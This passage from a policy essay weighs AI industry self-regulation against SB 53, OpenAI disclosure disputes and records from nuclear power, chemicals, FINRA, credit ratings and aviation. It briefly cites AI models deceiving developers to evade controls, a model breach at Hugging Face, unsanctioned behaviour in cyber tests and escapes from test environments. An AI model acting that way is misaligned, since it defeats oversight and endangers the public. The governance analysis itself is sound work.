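Bonta's case against OpenAI, the most prominent so far, rests on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. This may be partly because of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but the breach injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that a break-in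 at another company met neither condition.

A law such as SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own commitments, is also harder to enforce when those commitments are vague. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with strong cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

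Companies can respond by writing a separate, weaker promise for the law to enforce. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety rules, complains that Anthropic was the first to do this. Alongside its main safety policy, it published a "frontier compliance framework" that, on Calvin's account, contains no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Engineers need room to change a procedure that isn't working, but if the law doesn't enforce the stricter document, the public still relies on Anthropic's goodwill to keep the promises that appear only there.

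An older AI law in New York City has a longer record, but a poor one. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use automated tools to choose staff have had to publish a yearly audit for bias. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. As with the White House commitments, a lack of disclosure doesn't prove noncompliance, because an employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. City officials examined 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to a December 2025 report.

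That law applied to hundreds of ordinary employers, and the city mostly waited for complaints instead of looking for violations. A dozen frontier developers would be far easier to monitor. Even so, a law can achieve as little as a voluntary commitment if nobody checks compliance.

Legal powers make a large difference to what investigators can find out. If Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI had told the public about only a third of the incidents it admitted to his office. His investigators could demand documents and served a subpoena on 30 September, whereas METR depends on what Anthropic agrees to show it, and Wang and colleagues had only what companies chose to publish.

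### What companies would have done anyway

None of this evidence shows how companies would have behaved if they had promised nothing. If 12 of 16 signatories test their models for help with biological weapons, the promise may have changed the behaviour of ten companies if only two ran such tests before signing, but of just one if 11 did. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their results are consistent with either case. They suspect that the earliest signatories score better because the commitments matched what those companies were already doing.

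Comparing signatories with other companies would help, but the comparison has to account for where each group started. Suppose signatories improve from 50 to 70 per cent on some measure of safety in two years, while other companies improve from 30 to 45. The signatories' lead has grown from 20 points to 25, so the promise explains at most 5 points of their improvement if both groups would otherwise have improved equally. That assumption is doubtful, because companies that choose to sign may already be planning to do more. Almost every leading American developer has signed something, so there are also few companies to compare them with.

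Comparisons between kinds of rules have a similar weakness. Rost included voluntary commitments in a study of six ways to govern AI, and warns that the sample can't separate the effect of weak institutions from the effect of very capable models. Frontier developers have both, and because their models are hard to contain, a breach like the one at Hugging Face might have happened under strict rules too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, had to report unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 during the institute's cyber tests.

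Since January 2026, SB 53 has made it even harder to tell whether a developer that publishes its test results is keeping a promise, obeying the law or both. The auditors that the Joint Commitment requires could record what each company was already doing when it signed, while employees still remember and the documents are easy to find.

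## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Older industries have regulated themselves for much longer than the AI industry has, and some have enough non-members for a fair comparison with members. The table covers five of these industries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear plants, and Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme.

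| Industry | Why the scheme began | Who could punish | What people measured | What government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (INPO) | The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 | Other chief executives, the insurer and the federal regulator | Shutdowns, radiation doses, inspection grades | Licensed and inspected every plant |
| Chemicals (Responsible Care) | The Bhopal disaster of 1984 and falling public trust | The trade association, by expulsion | Management practices, not pollution levels | Made plants report toxic emissions |
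| Brokers (FINRA) | Reforms after the 1929 stock market crash | FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Rule breaches and customer complaints | Approved FINRA's rules and could overrule it |
| Credit ratings | Investors' demand for information about bonds | Almost nobody until 2007 | Defaults, often years after the rating | Gave ratings legal weight |
| Aviation | Crashes and public fear of flying | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Accidents and near misses | Certified aircraft, with much of the work done by manufacturers |

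### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards, but also told the industry to set and police its own. Nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power, later said the accident had taught them that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (quoted by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), 1999).

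The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in detail as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time of the commission's 2011 report, INPO was inspecting each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review its report. It also watched the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies.

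INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Bad grades also cost utilities money, because their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see the grades and charged the best sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover. Membership was legally voluntary but hardly optional in practice, and no utility had ever left.

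INPO's reputation for toughness dates largely from a dispute over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response, so it arranged more inspections and wrote more letters. The plant did not shut down until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to in 1987, more than two years after INPO first reported the problems. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

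Utilities probably had a stronger motive to make INPO work from fear that public anger would close their plants than from their shared liability for accidents. By law, if a nuclear accident causes more damage than private insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The blogger Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains INPO's success. But in 1979 the owners owed at most $5 million per reactor, far less than a utility would have lost if its plants had closed.

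### What the nuclear safety figures show

American reactors had more than 500 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1985 and about 50 in 2007, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. Events with serious safety implications fell from almost 2.5 per plant to 0.1, and workers' total radiation dose fell by more than 80 per cent.

The NRC had also become stricter. It stationed at least two inspectors at every site, made plants report serious events immediately and published more about their performance. *Development of an Industry Trends Program for Operating Power Reactors* (Travers, 2001), a paper by the agency's top official for operations, credits both the industry and the regulator. Every American plant belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so there is no comparison group to show how much each contributed.

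Ownership may have mattered too. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers, which lost income whenever a reactor stopped. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected several problems with the data and methods in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect. The sales came too late to explain the improvement of the late 1980s.

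Some of the figures may also make the industry look safer than it was. In 1989, INPO complained to the NRC that focusing too much on numbers such as unplanned shutdowns could encourage unsafe practices. An operator worried about the statistics may hesitate to shut down a reactor when necessary. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, disputed the NRC's claims of progress because some "high priority" safety problems had gone unresolved for nearly 20 years.

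Meltdowns are too rare to settle the matter. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. If the risk were 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. With 100 reactors, that risk would mean a meltdown about every 15 years. Hausman warned in an article for LSE (2014) that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

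Everyday failures at nuclear plants fell about tenfold, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves a good part of the credit, because it examined plants more closely than the government did. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). But INPO has always had a regulator behind it, so its record is little evidence of what it could have achieved alone.

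### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme, in 1989 and required all its members to join.

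The programme had over 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. The association could expel members, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000, the association had never expelled a member over Responsible Care.

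King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that plants had to send to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They compared members with non-members in four steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent.
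2. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.
3. They averaged the results for each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight.
4. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved, allowing for differences such as the company's size and how dirty it was to begin with.

This method separates a company's own progress from its industry's. Suppose a plant cuts its weighted emissions from 120 to 110 in a year, while the normal level for such plants drops from 100 to 85. The plant is cleaner than before, but its emissions are now 25 above normal instead of 20.

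Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a stricter method, which in effect compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left during the period, so this comparison relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

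The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half. Non-members began to improve faster after the programme started, perhaps because it drew attention to them. The study therefore can't rule out that Responsible Care helped the industry, but it found no evidence that joining made a company cleaner. Later research covering the years to 2001 found that members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

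The evidence on accidents is much more favourable to the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. Another method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The accident and pollution results are compatible if companies mainly fix problems that cost them money, since an explosion damages the company's own plant while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

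In 2005, the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. Certification should have helped if weak checking was the problem.

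Responsible Care's certifiers checked whether companies had the right management systems, not whether their pollution was below a certain level. Auditors under the AI companies' Joint Commitment will have a similar job. The law also came to require most of what Responsible Care did. According to Quality Digest, 87 per cent of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 per cent did by 2002.

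Responsible Care did protect its members' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. A scheme can evidently reassure outsiders without making its members cleaner than their rivals.

### FINRA's record with brokers

FINRA has the power to punish that Responsible Care lacked, because a broker it expels can no longer trade for the public. Critics complain that it rarely punishes large firms severely. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply fully. For example, a firm that saved $8 million a year on compliance and paid a $15 million fine every three years would be $9 million better off over those three years.

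Even FINRA's largest fines can be small for the companies that pay them. In 2021, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a record at the time. That was about 3 per cent of the company's revenue that year.

FINRA has also been slow to use a newer power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" and make them set money aside. It restricted none in the first year, though SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in investment disputes, used public records to identify at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Restricting none in a year still suggests too much caution, although SLCG's clients benefit from criticism of brokerages and FINRA must let a firm respond before restricting it.

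FINRA's most famous failure was missing the huge investment fraud that Bernard Madoff ran for many years while FINRA and its predecessor supervised his brokerage firm. The SEC, the government regulator, received several detailed complaints about Madoff and investigated, but it also missed the fraud. The fraud collapsed in December 2008, when Madoff confessed. Thomas argues that a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers much more easily than a reckless developer could hide among a dozen AI companies.

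The SEC has kept the model because it values FINRA's expertise, flexibility and lower cost. It had worse results with a looser, voluntary programme it started in 2004, which largely left the biggest investment banks to assess their own risks. The banks badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them, and Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. That September, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed", according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. FINRA's fines may be too low, but it at least has its own examiners and rules that a broker cannot rewrite.

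### Credit ratings and the companies that pay for them

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The main agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, once earned most of their money by selling ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated.

Credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers at different times, which let economists test whether who pays affects the ratings. Moody's was charging issuers by 1971, but S&P charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap disappeared after S&P started charging them too.

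In the 2000s, banks combined thousands of mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to rate them. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up.

Credit ratings can become inflated even when every agency is honest. Suppose a security doesn't deserve the top rating, but each of three agencies has a 20 per cent chance of giving it that rating by mistake. A bank that asks all three and publishes only the best rating has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting the top one, if the agencies' mistakes are independent. An AI developer that could consult several evaluators in private and publish only one report would have the same advantage. An industry body could remove that advantage by assigning evaluators or requiring developers to publish every result.

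Government rules made the problem worse. From 1975, the SEC let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and other regulators also used ratings in their rules, which gave the ratings legal weight. Congress gave the SEC power to supervise the rating agencies only in 2006, and even then barred it from regulating their methods. An AI law that gave a safe harbour to every certified developer without checking the certifiers would repeat this mistake.

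The main penalties for the rating agencies came years after the 2008 financial crisis. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's agreed to pay $864 million in 2017, to settle claims over their ratings before the crisis. Issuers still pay for most ratings.

### Aviation before and after the Boeing 737 MAX

In the 1950s, only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991, there were four or five a year, although airlines operated ten to twenty times as many flights. The risk per flight had fallen by a factor of roughly 30 to 60. Much of the improvement came from better engines and navigation, but airlines and manufacturers also learned to treat safety as a shared problem.

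Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident data and agree on remedies. The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, and credits the team along with new aircraft and new regulations.

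Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, use aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry groups can make frontier AI safer without overburdening companies. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) stresses that airlines don't compete on safety. Confidential reporting would suit AI developers too, since an engineer who sees a model escape its test environment may fear the consequences of reporting it.

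Someone still has to act on the data. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that airliners and helicopters had come fairly close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years.

The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies too heavily on a company's staff. The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers approve technical work on its behalf. In 2011, the oil spill commission praised this as a good way for industry and government to share experts. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people.

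In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and many of the FAA staff responsible for certification didn't know about the change. A congressional investigation also uncovered a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did approval work for the FAA, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

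This failure occurred under a government regulator, the FAA, which had the legal power to refuse to certify the plane but lacked the information to use that power well. An AI agency that could block releases would be in the same position if developers' employees supplied most of its evidence. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with those employees' work. Congress kept the system of delegation because the FAA could not easily replace so many engineers.

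### A regulator in reserve

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King argues that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supplied the outside pressure for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants, so a utility that ignored its peers could expect the government to find out.

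AI developers also face a credible threat, since the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. But that threat isn't tied to an industry standard. A developer could pass every test that the planned Standards Authority sets and still have to withdraw a model because of export controls, or ignore the Authority and face no penalty. To copy INPO, the Authority would need an agency that received its findings and had clear power to act on them.

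The pressure can also weaken over time. Camacho reports that Nieh now cites the nuclear industry's strong safety culture as a reason to reduce government inspections, though that culture developed partly because the inspections were strict. Many new reactor companies have also stayed out of INPO. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join the institute itself (Nuclear Newswire, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

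### Rivals as inspectors

There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, so a self-regulatory body could fit all their chief executives in one room. INPO brought together 26, and the small number helped make its private meetings embarrassing. But in a small group where, say, three companies judge one another every year, each has a reason to be lenient in the hope that the others will be lenient in return.

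INPO's inspectors could also share what they learned because most utilities in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own area and weren't competing for the same customers. An engineer from one utility could study another's control room and take good ideas home. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's training methods would learn valuable trade secrets, so OpenAI would probably restrict what the engineer saw.

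AI developers would therefore need independent inspectors with the technical skill that INPO got from its members. INPO recruits people with that skill for its permanent staff by matching industry salaries. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, roughly $950,000 per reactor. METR's staff already have wide access at Anthropic, but a common body could use the same methods at every developer and compare the results.

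Standard-setters can also lose their independence when they lobby for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the safety standards for US offshore drilling while opposing stricter government rules. Industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies worked in both. An AI standards body would be more credible if its members lobbied through a separate organization.

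### Losses that members share

Nuclear utilities had reason to watch each other because a single bad accident could have closed every plant in the country, and because they shared an insurer. AI developers have much less to lose from a rival's accident. After the breach at Hugging Face, the developers' chief executives had to answer questions at the White House, but their models stayed on sale. A company may also gain customers when a competitor has an accident.

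A jointly owned insurer could make the losses more equal. Suppose ten developers insure each other, and each pays a premium of $50 million a year. If a bad grade from an inspector raised one company's premium to $150 million, that company would have a reason to spend up to $100 million a year on improving its grade.

Insurance would still leave the worst risks uncovered. According to Thomas, the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while airlines insure a single aircraft for $750 million to $2 billion. Thomas also says that cyber insurers made little difference to security for decades, and eventually succeeded mainly by making customers adopt familiar precautions, such as prompt software updates. An AI insurer could probably do the same for basic protection against theft, but it would struggle to price the risk of losing control of a new model.

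### Results that people can count

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could track shutdowns and radiation doses at similar reactors for decades. Frontier AI has no such record, and the absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence of safety than it is in nuclear power. If five developers each had an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none occurred in three years.

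Smaller incidents are more useful because there are more of them. An industry body could count unauthorised break-ins by models, successful attacks on filters and the days a company took to fix each problem. But the number of incidents a company finds depends on how hard it looks. If one developer searches 500 million transcripts and another searches 100,000, the more careful company will probably report more incidents and look worse. A fair comparison would require the same search at both, preferably by an outsider.

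INPO also had more time than an AI body would have. It developed its methods around large conventional reactors and now has to adapt them to smaller, newer designs. A reactor can run for 60 years, so an inspection every two years is enough to track its condition. A developer that releases four models a year would release eight between such inspections. An AI body would have to inspect each developer's procedures continuously and test each important model, while keeping some of its measures unchanged long enough to tell whether safety was improving.
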